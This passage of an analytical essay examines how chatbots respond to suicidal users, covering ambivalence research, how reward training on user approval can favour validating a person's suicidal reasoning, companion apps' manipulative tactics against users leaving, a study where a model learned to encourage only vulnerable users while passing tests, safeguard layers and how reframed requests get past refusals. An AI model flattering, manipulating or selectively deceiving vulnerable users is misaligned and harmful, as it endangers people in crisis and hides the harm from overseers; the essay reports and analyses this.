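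This is a good reason not to promise everyone that the feeling will pass by morning. It is a weaker objection to the advice on how to respond, because a person can have suicidal thoughts for years and still be unsure about acting on them. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* also links more variable suicidal thoughts with a history of repeated attempts, so people who waver should not be assumed to be safer. For people whose thoughts are more constant, a long series of conversations offers more opportunities to bring in help than a ten-minute crisis does.

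Almost anything can look like ambivalence to someone who expects it, because they can take hesitation as a sign of ambivalence and assume that a person who doesn't hesitate has suppressed it. A review of Shneidman's *Autopsy of a Suicidal Mind* opens by stating that people who die by suicide "do not want to die", a claim that would be hard to disprove by observation. In *Can CCTV identify people*, researchers watched recordings of 60 suicide attempts and saw possible signs of ambivalence in 45 of them. Some of these people plainly tried to stop. But the researchers also counted waiting as a possible sign, and a person might wait because they are having second thoughts or because they are gathering their resolve.

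Estimates also vary with the question asked. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* cites studies in which 41 to 50 percent of survivors had felt ambivalent at the time of the attempt. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* reports that 85.4 percent of a sample of 888 people who had attempted suicide said they had felt ambivalent about wanting to die. If the lower figures are right, half or more of the survivors were not aware of wanting to live when they acted. Teismann and colleagues concede that little high-quality research on ambivalence exists, even though most experts consider it central.

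Brown and colleagues provide the best answer to this, because they rated the wish to live and the wish to die separately and made a prediction that could have failed. Their result supports the narrower claim that the balance between the two wishes matters, but it doesn't justify telling someone that they secretly want to live. A responder can avoid this mistake by asking whether the person wants to live and believing them if they say no, since the patients in most danger in that study had a strong wish to die and no wish to live.

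Some adults defend suicide as a considered choice, particularly for people with incurable illness. Shneidman had little patience with this view. He granted that nobody could deny the right to die by suicide, but thought its advocates imagined a solitary person with only one wish. A chapter summarised in suicideinfo.ca's *Resource Tag* argues that patients who seek a right to die generally want an end to pain or to dependence on others. That claim allows for exceptions, and for some patients no treatment will end either. Mixed feelings also do not invalidate other decisions, such as whether to have surgery or get divorced.

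The clinical evidence cannot settle that argument, and whether a choice made in distress is voluntary is a separate question. But the evidence does bear on what a chatbot should do when it cannot tell a settled choice from a crisis. An adult with a settled view loses something if a chatbot treats them as a patient, and may reasonably find it patronising, but they can still discuss their illness, their views on death and the law on assisted dying. If the chatbot instead helps with a method, and the user was in a crisis that would have eased by the next day, nobody can undo the mistake.

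### What a chatbot can and cannot copy

A chatbot cannot do much of what Shneidman did as a clinician, such as taking away what his patient was carrying or sitting beside her while she made a difficult call. He thought most therapists could manage only one or two highly suicidal patients at a time, and that these were the cases in which they most needed to consult a colleague. A chatbot may be talking to thousands of people in crisis at once, and usually nobody else is monitoring the conversations.

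Shneidman also believed that a therapist could show a highly suicidal patient more affection than would be proper in ordinary therapy. He saw this affection as part of a treatment that also involved relatives, other professionals and, if necessary, a hospital. A companion chatbot's warmth probably does help some people through the night, but a chatbot that offers affection without the other support may become one more reason not to call anyone.

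Other parts of the response need less training. Teismann and colleagues point to a Samaritans campaign that encourages the public to start a conversation with a stranger who seems in danger. A chatbot can ask a direct question, decline to help with a plan and suggest a specific person to contact, all in text. Testing is needed to show how reliably chatbots do these things.

A good response may be unwelcome at first. Shneidman's patient was angry before she was relieved, and if someone had asked her to rate his reply while she was still angry, she would probably have rated it poorly.

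## How training on user approval can teach a model to validate suicidal thinking

Chatbot developers train their models partly on ratings like the one Shneidman's patient might have given, which people make soon after reading a reply and before anyone knows its effects. This training can therefore favor a reply that agrees with a suicidal person over one that helps.

The families' lawyers tend to call this designing for engagement, but that phrase can refer to three practices. A company can reward a model when people keep using it, reward it when people approve of a reply, or instruct it to keep talking. Any of these could lead to the same harmful sentence, but a company would have to fix each one differently.

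### How ratings become a reward

RLHF usually starts with pairs of replies. The developer gives the model a prompt, collects two replies, and asks a person which is better. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to give each reply a score, r, that accounts for people's choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

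P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

How often one reply should beat another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each reply should win half the time. A reply that scores 1 point higher should win 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88 percent.

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. On its own, this could push the chatbot toward any odd text that the preference model happened to overrate, so the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as:

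maximise: average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is a reply, π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities for each reply, and π gives the new model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β makes drifting cheaper, so the training pushes harder toward high scores. (Many other papers put β in front of the penalty, which reverses its meaning.) The best possible solution is:

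π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised version, training just changes how likely each reply is among those the starting model could already give. A model that validates a suicidal person's reasoning after training must therefore have had some tendency to do so before.

### A worked example

Suppose a user, Leon, writes that his family would be better off without him. The model might acknowledge his pain, question his conclusion, and ask whom he could call. Or it might reply just as kindly but agree with him and say he has become a burden. Suppose also that before training on user approval, the model gives the second reply one time in five.

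Trained raters prefer the redirecting reply 73 percent of the time, so it scores 1 and the affirming reply scores 0. The developer then adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. People in Leon's state give a thumbs-up to 90 percent of affirming replies but only 50 percent of redirecting ones. As log-odds, those rates become scores of 2.2 and 0. The final reward is a weighted average of the raters' scores and the users' scores. With β set to 5, the results are:

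| Weight on users' thumbs | Redirecting reply's score | Affirming reply's score | Chance of affirming reply after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 50% |

At a weight of 0.4, the affirming reply scores 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88 and the redirecting one scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. Below a weight of about 0.31, the redirecting reply scores higher. At 0.4, raising the chance of the affirming reply from 20 to 50 percent adds about 0.084 to the average reward and about 0.045 to the penalty, so the change increases the training objective. If β were 10, the chance of the affirming reply would be 80 percent.

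The numbers are invented, and a real system scores far more than two replies. But the raters' judgments stay the same throughout this example, and the result doesn't depend on anyone at the company wanting longer conversations. Whoever set the weight may have had ordinary requests in mind, such as recipes and homework help.

### Why ratings can favour agreement

Raters may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, although they have not tested this. Thumbs-up data is collected this way. If Leon rates a reply about his family, he does so believing they would be better off without him.

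Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

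They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. This made the answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and more accurate on the others. RLHF can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the scores. However, these questions had known answers. A rater has no answer key for whether someone is a burden to their family, and so has less to weigh against the wish to be supportive.

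### Rewarding continued use

The most open account of training for engagement comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that a social chatbot should be entertaining, and that people who enjoy one will talk longer and come back. Paying people to rank replies was slow and expensive, so they labelled replies by what users did. In one method, they labelled a reply as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of further messages. In another, they labelled a reply as a failure if the user asked for a new version of it.

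The researchers trained small reward models on millions of these labels and left the chatbot unchanged. At each turn, the chatbot produced four replies, and the app sent the user the one the reward model scored highest. At least 10,000 new users tried each version for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
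|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations grew by up to 70 percent. The reward that lengthened conversations most was the weakest at bringing people back a month later, so "engagement" covers more than one target. User approval is another target, and when Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on users' star ratings, conversations grew by less than 10 percent.

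Applied to Leon, these labels would count against some of the best replies. If a reply persuades him to put down his phone and wake his brother, it counts as unengaging because he stops writing. If a reply agrees with him and he writes for another hour, it counts as a success. Chai's measures did not distinguish people who left because they were bored from people who left to get help.

In the month the paper appeared, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on Chai's app. His widow told the newspaper she thought he would still be alive without those conversations. The paper makes it plausible that a reward for continued use helped select some of the replies he received, because Chai was testing such rewards on its live app. But the company ran many versions side by side, and no public record shows which one he used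 or what the other candidate replies were.

That work is old, and its chatbot was far weaker than current ones. More recent evidence concerns how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a GPT model to simulate a person chatting on six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. The simulated user said goodbye after four replies. The researchers collected 200 answers to these goodbyes from each app and identified six manipulative tactics. Some answers implied that leaving would hurt the character, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye.

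Tactics like these could keep a suicidal person online when they were about to sleep or call a friend. The tactics are weaker evidence about training, since a character written as a jealous lover may object to a goodbye because jealous lovers in fiction do, even if the model was never rewarded for longer chats.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's best-documented failure came from rewarding user approval. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

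OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains that the company trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the same kind of shift as in Leon's example. According to OpenAI, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

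OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The company went ahead because of the users' reactions, so user approval was both a reward in training and a reason to launch.

OpenAI was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide. Those tests might not have caught the problem, because a model can answer a direct question about suicide well and still agree with someone who says nobody would miss them.

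As a remedy, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with users who enjoy flattery at first but later regret it. It would help less with users who depend on a chatbot and stay satisfied with it for months, and users who die by suicide can't give a later rating that corrects their earlier ones.

### What employees told The New York Times

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about these events. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that staff called the April update HH. It was one of a handful of candidates that OpenAI tested on users. Four employees said it stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations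 going and to validate users, but OpenAI released it anyway.

If the employees are right, engagement affected the outcome even though OpenAI did not mention a training reward for it in either of its accounts. Chai used engagement to choose between replies, while OpenAI used it to help choose which model to release. The effect can be similar, because a model that people return to for the wrong reasons is more likely to be released.

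OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March that staff called GG, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and those included GG as well as HH.

Adam Raine died two weeks before HH was released, so HH cannot account for his conversations unless he was in the small group that tested it early. His April conversations were more likely with GG. Alice Carrier's worst quoted exchanges came after HH was withdrawn, but OpenAI did not consider the model she was returned to free of the problem.

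The investigation also reports that OpenAI hired a company in early 2023 to measure how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

As early as 2020, Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that some answers contained disturbing detail. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

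In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was colder and said they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

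OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it watches whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness for most users, since people tend to abandon a tool that does not work, but people also return to things they depend on. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, their frequent visits would look like success in a count of daily users.

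A goal for the number of daily users is also different from a training reward. OpenAI could meet the goal with a better search feature or a lower price, and the Times does not report that anyone turned the 5 percent target into a reward. The goal is evidence of pressure on the people who decide how warm the model should be, but it is weak evidence about any one reply.

### When a few users are easier to please

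Most people would give a bad rating to a chatbot that encouraged them to harm themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether average ratings would therefore protect everyone. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs or to steal.

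When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them. The researchers then had only some users reward it. Background text implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sensible advice.

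This was the best strategy for earning reward because it pleased both groups. It also made the harm hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model scored no differently on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in a separate ticket-booking task it led the trained model to replace outright lies with subtler nudges.

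The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that susceptible users would reward encouragement. None of the settings involved suicide, and the 2024 model was much less capable than current ones. Still, the study shows that a model can learn to treat vulnerable people differently without being instructed to, as long as their ratings differ from other users' and some text distinguishes them. A suicidal user who talks to a chatbot for months provides plenty of such text.

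### Studies of real users

People seem to prefer replies that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did, on average. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception, law-breaking and self-harm. The models endorsed the action in 47 percent of the replies that took a clear position. That figure is an average over 20 kinds of harm, so the rate for self-harm could be much lower.

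The researchers then compared sycophantic replies with critical ones in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9 percent better and said they were 13 percent more likely to return to it for similar questions.

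The participants were ordinary adults discussing fairly minor disputes, and the researchers measured what they intended to do rather than what they did. A suicidal person might respond more strongly or quite differently. But the study supports two of the assumptions in Leon's example, that people rate replies higher when the replies agree with them and that they do so even when those replies worsen their judgement.

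Actual thumbs-up data provides further support. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than Claude's conversations usually did. They also found that a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for distortion. Better instructions to raters may therefore be only a partial fix.

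The researchers also found that potentially distorting conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not attribute the rise to any version of the model, since the kinds of people who leave feedback may also have changed. Their results on approval may not represent all users either, because most never give a thumbs up or thumbs down. This matters less for training, because a company that trains on these ratings has data only from the users who give them.

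### Written instructions to keep talking

The Raine family's lawyers offer a third explanation in the *First Amended Complaint*, alleging that OpenAI's 2024 instruction to stay in conversations about suicide was meant to increase engagement. They describe the instruction, along with GPT-4o's memory, humanlike manner, sycophancy and constant availability, as part of a single design to make users dependent.

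The instruction's wording is poor evidence that OpenAI wrote it for commercial reasons, because a company that had listened only to clinicians might have written much the same sentence. The lawyers would need internal messages or testimony to show that motive.

A written instruction and a reward can also conflict. The *Model Spec* discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI trained the April 2025 update, but the resulting model was still sycophantic. For the same reason, an instruction to help a suicidal user find other support does little if users give better ratings to replies in which the chatbot offers itself as the support.

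### Warmth and agreement

Users who want a warm chatbot usually have good reasons. Someone who lives alone may find it easier to describe their day to a friendly chatbot, and a person in crisis may stop talking if the first reply seems impersonal. The users who complained that GPT-5 was cold were not asking it to approve of suicide.

A single thumbs-up covers the whole reply. If Leon likes a message because it is gentle, his rating also rewards the model for agreeing that he is a burden. When warmth and agreement usually appear together, the ratings provide little basis for rewarding one without the other.

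Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that a developer could separate warmth from agreement. In one experiment, they varied the tone of the replies independently of whether the replies took the user's side. Agreement changed how right people felt, but a warm, humanlike tone had no significant effect. A model could therefore be affectionate and still disagree, at least in a single reply about an everyday dispute. The result also means that making a chatbot sound colder would not by itself make it less sycophantic.

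Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The amount is the smallest that stops training from making such agreement more common than it was at the start. In Leon's example it is 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28, the affirming reply's lead in reward, and subtracting it returns the chance of that reply to 20 percent.

One in five would still be far too often for a suicidal user, so the developer would need a larger penalty or a better starting model. The method also requires software that can recognise agreement, and the penalty would have to apply to "yes, you are a burden" but not to "yes, that sounds unbearable". Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only imply what they believe, which makes it hard to tell neutral replies from soft endorsement.

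### Tracing a harmful reply to a reward

Training on user approval may well explain some of the replies in the lawsuits, such as ChatGPT agreeing with Alice Carrier that calling a crisis line could feel dangerous, and telling Adam Raine that it was wise not to open up to his mother. It explains less well why ChatGPT would give Adam information about methods, as his family alleges. A model trained to answer questions may do that whenever its safety training fails, even if it hasn't learned to flatter users.

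Even the validating replies could have other causes. A model can pick up agreeable habits from the text it learned from before RLHF, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers do not know how much sycophancy comes from each stage. After weeks of messages about loneliness and distrust, agreement may also be the most likely continuation.

Little is publicly known about GPT-4o's training either. OpenAI says it released five major updates to the model in its first year, so Adam's seven months of chats probably involved several versions. In its first account of the April update, the company described thumbs-up data as a normal part of its training, but in its second it described the data as a signal that the update added. The versions Adam used may therefore have learned partly from users' approval, but OpenAI has not said how much weight it gave that approval or how the weight changed.

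To test whether training on user approval contributed to a particular reply, an investigator would need to know which version of the model wrote it and how OpenAI trained that version. They could then replay the conversation up to that reply many times, using both that version and one trained without the approval signal, and count how often each gave a similar answer. Only OpenAI has the models and training records for this test, and no such results are public for any of the deaths. A court could order OpenAI to hand over the records, but the second model may not exist, in which case someone would have to train it.

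## How safeguards work and where they failed

OpenAI had safeguards that should have stopped harmful replies or brought help. In August 2025 it described them as "a stack of layered safeguards". Layers protect people best when they fail for different reasons, but several of ChatGPT's depended on the model interpreting the conversation correctly.

### One message through the layers

Suppose a 16-year-old named Owen writes to ChatGPT late one night, "I won't be here at Christmas." He could mean that he'll be visiting his cousins or that he is thinking about suicide. The table shows his message passing through safeguards that OpenAI has described since August 2025. Some of them did not exist when Adam Raine used ChatGPT.

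| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it can miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained response | The model's reading of the chat | A hint, or a risk Owen mentioned weeks ago | An odd question about his holiday |
| Classifier | A risk score above a threshold | Danger that no single message shows | ChatGPT withholds a harmless reply |
| Crisis message | Suicidal intent, if the model recognises it | Someone who will not call a stranger | A phone number he does not need |
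| Break reminder | A long session | A short crisis | A brief interruption |
| Human review | An automated warning of serious risk | A crisis that moves faster than the reviewers | A stranger reads a private chat |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Signs of acute distress or serious risk | Anyone who has not set it up | A frightened family and a loss of trust |
| Police referral (August 2025 policy) | Reviewers see an imminent threat to other people | Someone who is a danger only to himself | Police at the door |

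In October 2025 OpenAI extended its written rule on self-harm to cover indirect statements and ambiguous ones that come with worrying details. Under that rule, ChatGPT should interpret Owen's message differently after a month of messages about being a burden than after a chat about flights. If it's unclear what he means, ChatGPT can ask him.

The crisis message depends on the model's own reading of the conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that the logic for referring people to a helpline was "built into model behavior", so a model that misread Owen's message would probably also fail to give him the number. A notice triggered by a separate program would be a better backstop.

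Break reminders, which OpenAI calls "gentle reminders during long sessions", depend on how long a user has been chatting, not on whether the user is in danger. A reminder might persuade Owen to go to bed, but he would not see one if he had been writing for only ten minutes.

Human review is slower than the automated steps. ChatGPT can now send alerts to a trusted contact, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour for reviewing them. An hour would be too late for the many people in the Innsbruck study who acted within minutes, but soon enough to help someone like Adam, who reported four attempts over two weeks.

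### Why so many alarms are false

The Raine family's lawyers cite OpenAI documentation saying that its moderation software is up to 99.8 percent accurate for self-harm. That figure is weak evidence that the software catches most suicidal messages, because such messages are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

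Suppose that a classifier catches 99.8 percent of those messages and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of all others. Out of a million messages:

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With signs of suicidal thoughts | 500 | 499 |
| Without them | 999,500 | 1,999 |

Only one flag in five would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

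A company can use different thresholds for different responses. A weak signal is enough to show a crisis number, because doing so does little harm if the user doesn't need it. Sending police to someone's home calls for much stronger evidence. A single threshold would either miss people like Owen or send police to the homes of people who are only writing fiction.

The number of people involved also limits what reviewers can do. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, it reported more than 900 million weekly users, so the same rate would give about 1.35 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would take about 2,800 full-time reviewers. A small team can therefore review only a few cases, and software has to select them.

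Even perfect detection of suicidal talk would not identify who is about to die. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes a September 2025 interview in which Sam Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. If that rough figure is right, they are about one in 900 of the people in the previous calculation. Many of the other 899 are in real distress and might be glad if somebody called, so they are not false alarms in the ordinary sense.

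### Detection without intervention

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI detected Adam's crisis, since its software flagged 377 of his messages, but did nothing. OpenAI's description of its system helps explain how this could happen. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who could ban an account or, if the threat was imminent, refer the case to the police. For users at risk of harming themselves, the company described supportive replies and helplines. It said it was not referring such cases to the police, out of respect for privacy.

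If the system worked that way while Adam was using it, nobody would have seen a high score on one of his messages. The lack of response would then have been a policy choice rather than a technical fault. Privacy is a serious reason not to call the police, since people may confide in ChatGPT because nobody else will find out. But it does not explain why the flags did not lead to stricter blocking, a more careful model or a direct question about whom Adam trusted, since none of these would have revealed anything to anyone else.

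The lawyers also point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, which they describe as stopping the conversation. In the exchanges they quote, ChatGPT only declines a request, and in one it offers to help with something else. The examples still support the family's case, because ChatGPT should have declined to answer Adam's questions about methods.

### Refusing a request or ending the conversation

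The Raine family wants ChatGPT to end any conversation that turns to suicide methods. Their complaint cites an open letter from September 2025 in which clinicians recommended a fixed reply whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would tell the user that it is not human and cannot give the support they need, then direct them to someone they trust or to 988.

The advantages of a fixed reply are that it stays the same however often a user returns, it cannot flatter anyone, and a company can easily check that it works. But the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes such a reply among its examples of bad ones: the assistant says it is not a therapist, recommends finding one and gives a hotline number. Another bad example is a message that changes the subject.

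Clinical practice mostly supports continuing the conversation, since trained responders decline to help with a plan but keep talking. If a chatbot ends the conversation as soon as someone discloses a suicidal thought, that person may hide the next one, and they may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. However, experts disagree about individual replies. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

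Privacy makes it even harder to handle a forced ending well. Ending the chat without telling anyone protects the user's privacy but leaves them alone. Telling a parent brings help in most homes, but may endanger a teenager if the parent caused the crisis. People who distrust crisis lines, as Alice Carrier did, may also say less if they expect the software to report them.

The case for continuing the conversation depends on the chatbot's replies remaining safe. Once it has started to help with a self-harm plan, even an abrupt ending is better than another harmful reply. A developer could combine the two approaches by letting the model talk normally and switching to a fixed message when a classifier detects repeated harmful replies.

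### What the Model Spec told ChatGPT to do

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI weakened its rules twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep people talking. The table compares the wording of the rules. The first two rows rely on quotations in the *First Amended Complaint*, and the last two on the documents OpenAI published.

| Version | On mental health conversations | On self-harm |
|---|---|---|
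| 2022 guidelines | No separate rule quoted | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it |
| May 2024 | "should not change or quit the conversation" | "not encourage or enable self-harm" |
| February 2025 | "should never change or quit the conversation" | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |
| October 2025 | Unchanged on this point | Same ban, extended to indirect signs of risk |

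The lawyers describe the 2022 guidelines as an absolute ban on discussing suicide, but the passage they quote is narrower. It bans content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a person who writes that they want to die is not clearly asking for that. OpenAI also says it had been training its models to answer such messages with empathy since early 2023, more than a year before the lawyers say the change happened.

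They are right that the February 2025 list of disallowed content omits self-harm. But they reproduce only that list and the 2022 guidelines, so they do not show that self-harm was still on a list in May 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom as the aims of the February revision, with guardrails still in place. Those aims could have led to looser rules even if OpenAI had no plan to increase engagement.

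The section that now covered self-harm contained both the ban in the table and an instruction to try to prevent imminent harm, although the complaint says it "merely" gave that instruction. OpenAI illustrates the ban with a reply that refuses to describe methods, gives the 988 number and offers to keep listening. The ban has "platform" authority, so users and developers cannot override it. If it conflicts with the advice never to quit, which has only "user" authority, ChatGPT should follow the ban.

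This weakens the family's claim that the instructions contradicted each other, because ChatGPT could have obeyed both by refusing to discuss methods and continuing to talk with Adam. The lawyers have a better argument about what the instructions emphasized. OpenAI gave the model detailed advice on sounding supportive but did not tell it to ask directly whether the person was thinking of suicide, which is the first question a trained responder asks.

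The lawyers also object that ChatGPT had to "assume best intentions" and could not ask users to clarify theirs. In the published document, the assumption of good intentions does not override specific limits, including the ban on enabling self-harm. The instruction not to ask about intent appears in a passage on illicit behaviour, such as building a bomb. Neither rule required ChatGPT to ignore what Adam had already said. Still, a model trained on a document that repeatedly discourages suspicion might become slow to question a doubtful explanation.

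In the October 2025 version, OpenAI added a rule that the assistant should support users' relationships with other people. For example, it must not tell a user that others could never see them as it does. ChatGPT had come close to this when it told Adam that he was not invisible to it. OpenAI said the revision made some longstanding goals more explicit. If this was one of them, the earlier version did not state a goal that was very important in Adam's case.

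### Why protection weakened in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safety training could degrade in long conversations, but did not explain why. Later research suggests some possible causes. Lu and colleagues observed chatbots drifting away from the assistant character after emotional disclosures. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own delusional messages made further delusional messages more likely. A harmful reply about suicide could likewise make further harmful replies more likely.

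Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. Suppose each reply to a suicidal user has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The probability of at least one harmful reply in n replies is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 percent after 100 replies and 63 percent after 1,000. A safeguard that looks excellent in a short test can therefore fail someone who writes every night for months, even if it doesn't weaken over time.

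The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in the wrong way. They say the company's August 2025 report on GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI originally tested the older model on single prompts. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent in those tests but 73.5 percent in tests with several turns. Length alone may not explain the drop. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a benchmark with the same category and describes it as deliberately challenging, so the questions in the later tests were probably harder too. Either way, a perfect score on single prompts was poor evidence that GPT-4o would be safe over months of conversation.

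OpenAI has since tried to give the model a better record of earlier danger through its safety summaries. OpenAI reports that in more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary wrongly recorded that Owen was suicidal, ChatGPT might treat his ordinary questions with suspicion for as long as the system kept it. If the summary left out his real disclosure, a dangerous request in a new chat could look harmless again.

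The summaries also create a privacy problem because they record someone's worst moments. OpenAI says it uses them only for serious safety concerns. The loss of privacy seems reasonable for a person at real risk, but people who never wanted such a record may disagree.

### What a workaround shows

A stated fictional or academic purpose can change a model's reply, because the same information may have innocent uses. In the February 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI accepted that the assistant would sometimes provide information in one framing that it should refuse in another, and called this "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". Its example was shoplifting, where the model usually has no way to know what the user intends. Adam's case differed from that example because he had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts many times.

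The more skill a workaround takes, the more it reveals about the user's intent. Researchers test models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals. A safeguard that fails only against an elaborate jailbreak still protects nearly everyone, and a user who gets past it has clearly worked to do so. But if a teenager can get past it with one ordinary sentence, a student or novelist could do the same by accident, and the developer could have found the weakness through ordinary testing.

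OpenAI's October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations shows how a company can prepare better for skilled attacks than for ordinary distress. Its jailbreak tests cover crime, violence, hate and sexual content but have no category for self-harm. The updated model still failed 11 percent of the difficult tests on self-harm instructions, which OpenAI ran without adding a known jailbreak.

In OpenAI's favour, a user who gives a false purpose after a refusal probably understands that ChatGPT would not help with the real one, which is some evidence that they deliberately tried to get past the safeguard. That evidence is weaker if ChatGPT suggested the purpose first, as the family alleges. A developer also cannot simply block everyone who gives that purpose, because a crime writer may give it truthfully. The earlier messages are often the only way to tell the writer from the person in danger,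 so a safeguard that ignores them will either refuse the writer or help the person in danger get harmful information.

### The safeguards in late 2026

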